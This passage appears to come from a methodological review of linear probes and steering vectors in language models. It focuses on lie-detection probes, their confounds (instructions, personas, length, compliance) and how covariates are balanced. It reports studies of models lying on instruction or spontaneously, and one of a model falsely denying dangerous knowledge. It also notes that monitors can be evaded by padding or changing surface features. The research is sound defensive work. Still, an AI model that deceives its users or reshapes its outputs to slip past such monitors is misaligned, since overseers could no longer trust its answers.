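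Kumar concludes that the probes detect the deceptive prompt, not whether the deception succeeds. They might still detect an intention to deceive, which would be useful for monitoring, but in these data the instruction to deceive and the intention occur together.

Luikham compared lies on instruction with spontaneous ones in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive, as in the factory scenario, and the judge sorted the answers afterwards. Honest and deceptive answers came from the same lists of temptations, so the prompt couldn't easily give the label away. In the other setting, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, by fabrication or by omission. Probes that had to name the kind of answer were right this often:

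| Training data → test data | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed → instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

The prompt contained the word "fabrication" or "omission", which makes the perfect scores in the top row less impressive. Probes trained with this instruction rarely identified the type of deception when the instruction was missing. They did better when they only had to separate deception from honesty. The best of them averaged 89 per cent across the two classes, compared with 93 per cent for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

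The instructed and spontaneous directions were partly aligned over the tokens of the answer, with a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Both cosines rose when Luikham projected out the general difference between the two settings. At the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, they were only 0.05 and 0.01.

Yet the instructed direction from that last prompt token worked better for steering towards fabrication. Adding it to the activations on spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the corresponding spontaneous direction raised it to 46. One explanation is that the instructed direction works like an instruction to lie. If so, including the instruction in the direction would help researchers produce lies for testing but make it harder to detect lies that nobody requested.

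### True and false answers under one persona

A researcher can remove the instruction's influence by using the same prompt for true and false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with fifteen personas whose views contradict the facts. Five come from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five from history, such as a medieval physician.

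The system prompt named the persona without dictating its answers. Each persona received about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its views conflict with the facts, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as the persona. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly as personas. After one researcher checked the results by hand, 1,486 questions remained, with two answers from each model, for a total of 8,916 responses.

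In this form, a probe can predict every label from the system prompt alone, because all the false answers come from personas. The researchers therefore inserted the assistant's true answer after the persona's prompt as well, as if the persona had given it. A probe then has to distinguish a flat-earther who says the Earth is flat from one who says it is round.

They suspected that earlier probes had learned three features that usually accompany true answers, and built a test for each in which the feature accompanies false answers instead:

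- Likelihood. Earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers, and a scoring rule rewards them, so the model becomes more likely to give a wrong answer next.
- Persona belief. The prompt introduces someone who privately believes a falsehood, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- Compliance. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, while "[11]" has the right ones.

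The table shows the AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the earlier probes differ mainly in the contrast they were trained on.

| Training contrast | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
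| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?", asked after each answer | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and deceptive DolusChat answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
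| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of the nine rows above the new probe, the second row is the researchers' own adaptation of the first, and the other eight are earlier methods. All nine methods scored below chance on at least one of the three tests. Eight of them scored below chance on compliance, so they ranked a correct answer in the wrong brackets as less honest than a wrong answer in the right brackets.

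The new probe was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical elements, in three equally common formats. In two, the model makes a true or false statement, in affirmative or negated form. In the third, the system prompt tells the model always to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, and the training data include both answers, each labelled by whether it is correct. This format separates truth from both compliance and likelihood, because the wrong answer is the obedient one and the models gave it more than 99 per cent of the two answers' combined probability.

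The perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed the training data to remove those confounds. The result with a shared persona prompt is better evidence, but that test resembles the third training format, since a persona prompt also makes the false answer the obedient and likely one. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe nearly passed all three tests but scored only 0.17 with a shared persona prompt, so these features don't explain every failure.

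### Likelihood and compliance are not parts of lying

Wrong answers earlier in a prompt can make a false answer likely without changing the model's knowledge, so likelihood has a probability of necessity (PN) near zero for lying. But likelihood is still partly an effect of lying, because developers train models to be honest. This training makes a false answer less likely in an ordinary conversation, which may show in the activations. Balancing likelihood therefore removes part of lying's total effect.

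The loss from controlling for improbability is acceptable in a monitor. Lies that researchers insert are improbable if the model would never have written them, but lies that the model generates itself usually aren't. A direction that depends on improbability would miss these self-generated lies, which matter most for monitoring.

Lying can also be compliant or noncompliant. A model goes against its training when it lies unprompted but follows its instructions when it lies on request. The test uses a rule about brackets, and a researcher can safely balance whether the model follows it because that doesn't affect whether the answer is a lie. Someone could object that breaking a rule is part of lying, since every lie breaks the rule against asserting what one believes false, but that is a different rule from the one in the test.

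### Whose belief counts?

Persona belief is harder to classify. A flat-earther who says the Earth is flat isn't lying, because they believe it. But the language model playing the flat-earther may represent the Earth as round, and if the model is the speaker, the same sentence contradicts the speaker's belief.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a response that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked for consistency by asking each question five times. Under this definition, the persona's belief is a nuisance variable that a good probe should ignore.

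If the persona counts as the speaker, lying depends by definition on what the persona believes. Every label under the shared persona prompt would then flip, because the flat-earther lies when he says that the Earth is round. Swapping the two labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the new probe would score 0.024 instead of 0.976. The "Did you lie?" probe would rise from 0.33 to 0.67, and on Gemma 4 from 0.17 to 0.83. Which probe is best therefore depends only on the definition, since the activations and the probes stay the same.

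Gupta and colleagues chose the opposite label for a very similar case. They had Llama 3.3 70B complete sentences as a medieval peasant and counted its false statements as honest, because they came from the character's limited knowledge and not from any wish to mislead. A probe trained on role-play with a motive to lie flagged 96 per cent of these statements, all of them false alarms under their labels. Von Klinski and colleagues used the same training contrast and model, but they count it as a success when a probe flags a medieval physician's false statements.

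The researchers use the default belief because a user who reads that the Moon landing was faked receives the same misinformation whether the model was deceiving or performing. They concede that such responses aren't clear examples of deception. Their argument is good for a misinformation monitor but weaker for one meant to detect hidden aims, since a model that plays an astrologer at a user's request isn't hiding anything.

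### Sarcasm, recital and translation

Gupta and colleagues also tested false statements that few people would call lies under either choice of speaker. They used two existing probes, one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on role-play with a motive to lie. All the test cases were meant to be honest:

| Test | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, recital of a scripted lie | 87 to 100% |
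| Translation or paraphrase of somebody's lie, statements by an alien | Under 36% |
| Statements by a medieval peasant | 4% for one probe, 96% for the other |

In the recital test, the model plays an actor whose script tells him to say that his grandmother had urgent surgery. The same words could be used to lie, but here nobody asserts them. The false alarms suggest that the probes respond to falsehood or theatrical framing and don't separately detect assertion. This is because the training data contain no openly false statements labeled honest.

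The lower rates call for some caution. The published alien example includes the claim that Russia is the largest country on Earth, which is true, so a probe for falsehood should not flag it. In the published translation example, the model adds a note after the Spanish about how well it kept the tone. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over the whole response, so such harmless commentary may have diluted the score for the lie.

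False alarms have practical consequences. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied a training scheme that uses a lie detector to select which answers go to an expensive but reliable reviewer. With the cut-off set to catch 99 per cent of lies, the share of undetected deception after training was 34 per cent for the smallest Llama model and 14 per cent for the largest. But when the detector's training data came from a different kind of task, false alarms could rise to impractical levels. They conclude that the detector's data must cover the situations in which developers will use it.

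### When two labels always agree

Selecting or weighting texts can't separate two features that never come apart. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two possible labels perfect aliasing, and studies it with a simple game. The prompt tells a model a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. If the secret is 1, the labels are:

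| | Asked by an ally | Asked by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game calls for | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on these conversations therefore gets the same data whether it is meant to detect the truth or the required answer, and no amount of this data can show which one it has learned. Residual scores can't separate them either, because the two labels correlate at 1 and partialling out one leaves nothing of the other.

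Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. A truth probe trained only on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. For rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the true one, so the same probe detects the required answer with an AUROC of 0.994. A probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

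Good performance on allies doesn't show how well a probe will perform on rivals. For one version of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, two probes both had perfect accuracy on allies, but one scored 0.080 on rivals and the other 0.986. Training only on allies doesn't always reverse the ranking, either. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, probes trained this way scored 0.815 and 0.969.

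The comparison is limited because the probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples. The prompt also states the secret outright, so the probe may only find a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance doesn't prove that the truth has disappeared.

A similar reversal may explain one of Moustafa and colleagues' results. Their standard probes scored only 0.13 to 0.14 when a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. The researchers suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite direction from an ordinary fabrication. More simply, the probes may have learned compliance, since safety training favors denying dangerous knowledge over admitting it. Probes trained on half of these examples, using activations from after a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the other half, so the activations did contain the information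 needed to detect these lies.

In the persona dataset, an answer is also false exactly when it contradicts the model's default belief, because Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant answered incorrectly. The new probe may therefore track either the model's belief or the actual facts. Lying depends on belief, and separating the two would require questions that the model consistently gets wrong. On those questions, the model's sincere answer is false but not a lie, and the correct answer contradicts its belief.

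### Removing style and entropy

Tone of voice is clearly a nuisance variable, because people can lie or tell the truth in any style. Kumar's probe for the largest Gemma 3 model fell from an AUROC of 0.993 to an average of 0.485 when the model had to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. A probe whose training data included four of the styles, in both lies and truthful answers, averaged 0.983 on the other four. Kumar credits the varied training data, but that probe also used a different layer, where an ordinary probe already averaged 0.921. Most of the recovery may therefore have come from the change of layer. The probe trained on varied styles performed no worse on answers in the ordinary style.

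Kumar also tested entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. An earlier study had found higher entropy when models lie, so a lie probe might measure only the model's uncertainty. For four models and three datasets, Kumar subtracted from the probe's score the part that entropy predicted. The correlation between score and entropy never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, so the subtraction removed at most 21 per cent of the score's variance. It lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

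For comparison, removing 25 per cent of the variance from one psychopathy scale changed nearly all its relations with other measures. The part of the lie score that entropy predicted evidently did almost nothing to distinguish the two classes. The correlation was positive in some cases and negative in others, which also counts against entropy as a consistent sign of lying.

The result shows that these probes don't need entropy, but it is weaker evidence that removing entropy would be harmless elsewhere. The instruction to lie separated the two classes almost perfectly, so a probe could lose many other cues, including some that belong to lying, and still score close to 1. Spontaneous lies would be a stricter test, because there would be no instruction to make up for what the subtraction removed.

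## How can a researcher decide which covariates to balance?

Subtracting entropy barely reduced the performance of Kumar's lie probes, but it might hurt performance on other data. How a researcher should treat a covariate depends on its relation to the concept and on what the direction is for.

### One length gap, four purposes

Suppose that lying moves activations by one unit along a first axis, and that a second axis records how short the answer is. In the training data, lies are one standard deviation shorter than true answers. Within each class, the readings on both axes vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The raw difference of means is then (1, 1) and the length-balanced one is (1, 0). If m is the distance between the class averages along a direction and s is the spread within a class, the AUROC is Φ(m / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new data,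 the two directions score as follows:

| Lies in the new data | Raw direction | Length-balanced direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter than true answers, as in training | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| As long as true answers | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.76 |

A monitor that will only see data like its training data should use the raw direction, even if the length gap is an accident of collection, as long as the gap recurs. The gap's origin helps predict which row will apply. Accidental gaps tend to vanish in data from another source, while gaps caused by lying tend to return, at least until liars have a reason to write more.

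Someone who wants to get past a monitor has a reason to change any surface feature that leaves the act intact, meaning any feature with a low probability of necessity (PN). Length is one such feature, so a researcher who expects people to try to evade the monitor should balance it even if lying really does shorten answers.

A direction that must also work on long lies is better off without length, even though length is a mediator. In the example, removing it lowers AUROC by 0.08 on ordinary lies and raises it by 0.26 on padded ones. Removing the mediator is a mistake only if the researcher wanted the total effect of lying, or presents the result as if it measured that. The case for removing length doesn't extend to constitutive features. A liar can pad an answer and still lie, but someone who wants instructions for a bomb has to refer to the bomb somehow, even if they avoid the word.

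When used for steering, the raw vector pushes answers towards brevity as well as falsehood. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, count a steering vector as representing a concept only if adding it changes that concept and no other concept that can vary independently of it. The length-balanced vector is the better candidate by that standard. It may still shorten answers, because lying may itself lead the model to write less, so the researcher has to measure the length of the steered answers.

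The last purpose is to support a claim that the model represents lying. The raw direction isn't enough evidence for this, because a model that represented only length would also produce one. Balancing length rules out that explanation. But removing part of the concept could make the residual direction fail even if the model represents the concept well.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that claims about linear representation are well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. One of their examples is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for "my" and "your" stones reached 99 per cent. Someone who tested only the first definition could have concluded that the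 model had no linear representation of the board.

### Weighting to a target population

A researcher can weight the texts so that a gap has the same size as in a stated population, such as the answers that a monitor will check, rather than keeping the whole gap or removing all of it. Each text's weight is its group's target share divided by its group's current share.

In the earlier dataset of 50 lies and 50 true answers, 80 per cent of the lies and 40 per cent of the true answers were short. Suppose a randomized experiment shows that lying raises the share of short answers by 15 percentage points, and that careless collection added the other 25. In the target population, 40 + 15 = 55 per cent of lies are then short. Each short lie therefore gets a weight of 0.55/0.80 = 0.69, and each long lie a weight of 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. Short lies have an average score of 3.0 and long lies 2.4, so the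 weighted average for lies is 0.55 × 3.0 + 0.45 × 2.4 = 2.73, which is 1.49 above the average for true answers. The raw gap was 1.64 and the fully balanced gap was 1.40. Weighting therefore removes the 0.15 that came from collection and keeps the 0.09 that lying caused through length.

Weighting also loses less data than balancing here. A common measure of the effective number of texts is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 50 lies are equivalent to about 36 in this case, compared with 25 if the researcher weights the lies until only 40 per cent are short. The long lies still receive extra weight, so systematic unmatching remains a risk if they are unusual in some further way.

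The AxBench data that Xenos and colleagues called balanced had topics in their natural proportions. The natural proportions are harder to find for lies, because nobody knows which answers in ordinary use are lies. A researcher without a random experiment can try several plausible proportions and report how much the direction changes between them.

### The procedure

1. Write down the definition and the purpose before looking at any directions. For lying, the definition has to say whose belief counts when a model plays a persona. The purpose should name the texts on which the direction will be used and say whether their authors can adapt to it.

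2. Look for natural examples in all four cells of concept by covariate, such as short lies, long lies, short true answers and long true answers. Natural examples show what the rare combinations look like before a rewriter's habits enter the data. They may also show that long lies are mostly rehearsed ones, in which case matching on length would bring in rehearsal.

3. Estimate PN and the probability of sufficiency (PS) with human labels. The researcher changes the covariate in perhaps 100 texts that have it and adds it to 100 that don't. At least two people then label the results without knowing which treatment the team hopes to justify. If none of the 100 replacements changes a label, the PN for texts of that kind is probably below 3 per cent. For cluster concepts, the researcher also has to change features in groups.

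4. Choose a treatment. If changing the covariate often changes the label, its meaning should stay, and only interchangeable ways of expressing it need balancing. If changing it almost never matters, the history of the dataset decides. A collection artefact or a confounder should normally go. An effect of the concept can stay, or go if the purpose requires it. Where a gap has several sources, weighting can keep one part and drop another.

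5. Compare the raw and residual directions on clear cases, on counterexamples in which the covariate points the wrong way, and on related concepts. For lying, the counterexamples include long lies and short true answers. The related concepts include sincere mistakes, fiction and omission.

Tests on related concepts can show that a direction is broader than its name. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used 16 prompts from a taxonomy of deception to produce probes for different kinds of deception, then compared the probes' scores. The probes fell into a small number of clusters. In one cluster, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with each other. The score of a "forgery" probe of this sort would rise for white lies almost as reliably as for forgeries.

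Both directions should stay fixed during the comparison. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 versions of a system prompt and scored truth probes on conversations with rivals. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe fitted once, on a reference prompt, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same conversations, so most of the apparent change in the model came from refitting. A fixed probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu moved fixed probes to a task in which the model had to infer the secret, one fell to 0.282 on a model whose refitted probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting results from both fixed and refitted probes.

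### When a cell is empty

Sometimes researchers find no examples for one of the cells in the second step, such as refusals without an apology. Park and colleagues' notion of causal separability helps them decide whether to keep looking. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four cells. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't become French and Russian at once.

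If the concept and the covariate are separable, the cell is empty only because nobody has found or written texts for it. The ally and rival game is an example until someone adds rivals. Jayabahu cites a similar result by Lennart Bürger and colleagues from 2024. A truth direction computed only from affirmative statements was mixed with a direction that depended on whether a statement was affirmative or negated, and adding negated statements separated the two. Until the researcher fills the cell, the direction's name should mention both possibilities, as in "lying or following an instruction to lie".

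If a covariate can't be separated from the concept, as fourteen lines can't be from sonnets, the researcher will find no examples of the concept without it. The difference in that covariate between positive and negative examples is then part of the concept, and the researcher should not balance it.

A covariate can still be part of the concept when all four cells are full. People write harmful and harmless requests both with and without the word "bomb", yet many of the harmful requests that contain it become harmless if "bread" replaces "bomb". Separability makes balancing possible, but the researcher has to justify it by PN and the purpose.

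Park and colleagues also connect separability with geometry, which suggests that a researcher could determine it from the model's vectors. They first show that ordinary angles between these vectors have no fixed meaning. A language model compares a vector for the context with a vector for each possible next word. Stretching or shearing the word vectors, with a compensating change to the context vectors, leaves every prediction the same but can change the angles. In two dimensions, for example, a shear that leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a right angle into one of 45 degrees.

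They therefore define a causal inner product, which measures angles so that separable concepts are at right angles by definition. They estimate it from the vectors for the words in the model's vocabulary, by rescaling the space so that these vectors vary equally and without correlation in all directions. This method assumes that knowing a random word's value on one concept reveals little about its value on a separable one. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes this inner product for pairs of concepts and treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability.

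That inference is weak for a researcher who has to choose covariates. Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that even random concepts are almost at right angles in such a high-dimensional space, and that the rescaling can produce this result even when the concepts aren't separable. The theory also covers only the model's last layer, while researchers take many concept directions from middle layers. Whether a lie can be long depends on what a lie is, so a researcher can settle it by writing a long lie.

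### Six covariates

The table applies the procedure to the three concepts, assuming that each direction will be used in a monitor whose data may differ from the training data. "Refusal" here means the act of declining.

| Covariate | Kind | Treatment | Result that would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in fabricated lies | Mostly an artefact, perhaps a small effect | Balance | A random experiment finds a large gap, and the monitor will see only lies that nobody has padded |
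| Length in omissions | Effect of leaving out a fact | Weight to its natural size | The gap disappears when labellers recheck the short honest answers |
| Sentence frame in harmful requests | Artefact | Balance by rewriting | Labellers often change the label when only the frame changes |
| Key nouns in harmful requests | Context-dependent feature | Keep what they refer to and balance the choice of synonym | Replacing the thing named with a harmless one rarely changes the label |
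| Opening phrase in refusals | Context-dependent feature | Balance the phrase and keep the rest of the reply | Labellers usually stop calling the reply a refusal without it |
| System prompt in lie data | Confounder | Use the same prompts for lies and true answers | The raw direction finds uninstructed lies better than the balanced one does |

The treatment of fabricated lies relies on studies of people, which found a very small difference in length. A particular language model could behave differently, so the random experiment is worth running on the model itself. A researcher who prefers to balance length for omissions should pad them rather than cut the honest answers.

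The sentence frame is the easiest case, because Wang and colleagues showed by swapping words that probes rely on it, and nothing suggests that it affects harm. But "How do I make" and "How do I recognise" could both count as frames, and exchanging them changes what the person wants. If labellers report many such cases, the researcher has defined the frame too broadly and should exclude the verb from it.

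Whether to balance the opening phrase depends more on how the researcher defines the concept than it does for any other covariate in the table. A researcher who defines the concept as the model's decision before it replies should not balance the opening phrase. For the system prompt, the missing combination is a persona's prompt followed by a true answer, and von Klinski and colleagues created it by inserting true answers after the prompt. The model would rarely have given those answers itself, so a researcher who uses this method must also balance likelihood.

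### Steering where the model already succeeds

A vector can be highly accurate on the task it was built for and still have a simple fault. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) proposes a test called cross-rule transfer, which applies the vector to related problems that the model already solves. A vector that repairs the model's reasoning should not change those answers.

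In Yuan and Vlachos's problems, a model must decide whether one statement entails or contradicts another. "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Without worked examples, Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. To correct this, Yuan and Vlachos took the model's average activation on 100 contradictions it had labelled correctly after seeing worked examples, and subtracted its average activation on 100 it had labelled wrongly without them.

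Every problem in both groups is a contradiction, so this contrast balances the type of problem. But the output label is perfectly aliased with success, because every success ends with the word "contradiction" and every failure with the word "entailment".

When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only on contradiction problems, accuracy reached 100 per cent. When they added it on 500 entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent because the model labelled 298 of them as contradictions. Adding the vector only when the model wrote its final label corrected every error on the contradiction problems, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning corrected none. On three other reasoning benchmarks, raising the score of the label word gave the same accuracy as adding the vector. The vector evidently encoded the answer "contradiction" rather than an ability to recognise contradictions.

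The main result comes from one small model and may depend on the vector's strength. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but their published figures show perfect accuracy on the source task at three lower strengths. A weaker vector might therefore have passed.

The test is still easy to adapt. To check an honesty vector, a researcher can add it while the model answers yes-or-no questions that it already answers honestly. If correct answers of "yes" turn into "no", the vector contains a preference for the word "no". Steering against the refusal direction of Zhao and colleagues revealed a similar preference when it changed a harmless "No" to "Certainly".

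### A horse probe that never saw a horse

Cross-rule transfer requires a model that produces answers. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), a study of image recognition, offers a check for directions that are only used to detect a concept. The study trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Each probe was trained on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without.

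For each object, they then trained a second probe on pictures that didn't contain it. For horses, they collected pictures without a horse that the first probe had wrongly classified as having one, and trained the second probe to distinguish these from ordinary pictures without horses. They then tested it on pictures that did contain horses. Across all 148 objects, the second probes were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, while the ordinary directions for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

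An accuracy of 81 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned what a horse looks like. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute the shared part to spurious features such as the pasture behind the horse, but some of it may belong to the concept. A picture that fools a horse probe could show a cow, and a probe trained on cows can learn about legs and hooves. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, but this is also true of parts of a cluster concept.

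This matters because they also projected the second direction out of the first. For cars, images generated to show what the direction responds to then contained much less road and vegetation. That is encouraging, but for horses the same projection might remove the legs along with the grass. The check can detect that two directions overlap, but a person still has to look at the false alarms to decide what the overlap contains.

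A researcher can run the same check on text. A harm probe's false alarms are the harmless requests it flags. The researcher can train a second probe to distinguish these from other harmless requests, then test how well it detects harmful ones. If the first probe has learned harmfulness, the second should do poorly. If the second does almost as well as the first, the researcher can read the flagged requests and list the features they share as candidates for balancing.

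In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test picture with a random one. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent, and that of the difference of means from 80 to 54. The probes may have relied on backgrounds, or the pasted pictures may have looked so odd that ResNet50 processed them badly. The accuracy of probes trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63 to 59 per cent, so the pasting had not destroyed all the information about the objects. But these probes started with lower accuracy, which left less room for a drop.

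### Why accuracy falls after balancing

Balancing a contrast dataset produces the same uncertainty. Suppose that a direction for harmful requests has an AUROC of 0.95 on ordinary test data, and that it falls to 0.80 after the researcher balances the key nouns. The researcher may have removed a nuisance that had inflated the first score, or part of what makes the requests harmful. The residual direction may also be noisier because it comes from fewer texts. (If the fall is in accuracy and the AUROC hasn't changed, the cut-off is probably at fault and the direction may be fine.)

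Noise is the easiest of these to test. The researcher draws random samples from the unbalanced data, each with as many texts as the balanced dataset, and computes a raw direction from each. The smaller sample explains the fall if these directions also score about 0.80, but not if they stay near 0.95.

A researcher can use the edited texts from the third step to tell whether a covariate is a nuisance or part of the concept. In some pairs of these texts, changing only the covariate changed the human label, as with a request about a bomb and the same request about a garden. Suppose the raw direction scores the harmful request higher in 90 of 100 such pairs, but the residual direction does so in only 55. Balancing has then removed something the labellers used to identify harm, and the fall is at least partly overcontrol. If both directions rank 90 pairs correctly, the lost accuracy probably came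 from a feature that didn't affect the labels.

Counterexamples alone can't determine which covariates to balance. A direction from data with balanced nouns may do better than the raw direction on history questions about bombs and on harmful requests in mild language, but still fail to distinguish a bomb from a garden. In that case, balancing has removed both a nuisance and part of the concept, and the researcher should undo some of the balancing, for instance by balancing only synonyms.

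No edited pairs exist for length in fabricated lies, because changing the length of a lie never makes it true. If performance falls after balancing length, the direction hasn't lost part of the concept of lying, but it may have lost an effect of lying. To find out, the researcher can test the raw and balanced directions on new answers from authors randomly assigned to lie or tell the truth. If the raw direction also does better on those, and its advantage disappears among answers of equal length, lying itself makes length informative. If the raw direction has no advantage on the new answers, the original gap was probably an artefact.

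### Can researchers keep any feature they like?

This procedure could be used to excuse bad directions. A team whose harmfulness probe only counts keywords could claim that the keywords are part of harmfulness. The team would also have many datasets to choose from, since six covariates with three possible treatments each give 3⁶ = 729. If the directions from these datasets were equally good and their measured AUROCs differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would appear about 0.06 better than the average. Directions from overlapping data share much of their noise, so this gap would be smaller in practice, but a team that picked the best one after seeing the results would still overstate its success.

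The choice of contrast can greatly affect a probe's performance. According to Jayabahu, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributed 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC among about 2,000 deception probes to the system prompts used to train them, even though all the probes were tested on the same data.

The remedy is to make the choices before seeing the scores. A team can publish its definition, the edits it will make, the instructions for its labellers and the PN above which it will treat a feature as part of the concept. It can also fix its test sets and say which result would reverse each treatment, as in the last column of the table. The team with the keyword probe would then have to predict that labellers will change their verdict when a keyword is replaced by a synonym. Labellers mostly won't change it, so the team would have to balance the keywords.

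A definition fixed in advance can still be a bad one. A team could define lying so that its favourite feature counts, and keep to that definition throughout. But other people can then see the definition and apply a different one to the same texts. For example, the dispute over whether a flat-earther persona lies is easy to follow because both sides state whose belief they count, and anyone can reverse the labels and recompute the scores.

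Reporting both the raw and residual directions lets readers choose for themselves whether to balance a covariate. The report should contain both vectors, the cosine between them, and their scores on every test set, including the sets where the preferred direction did worse. A reader who needs to catch padded lies can then use the length-balanced vector even if the team that built it preferred the raw one.
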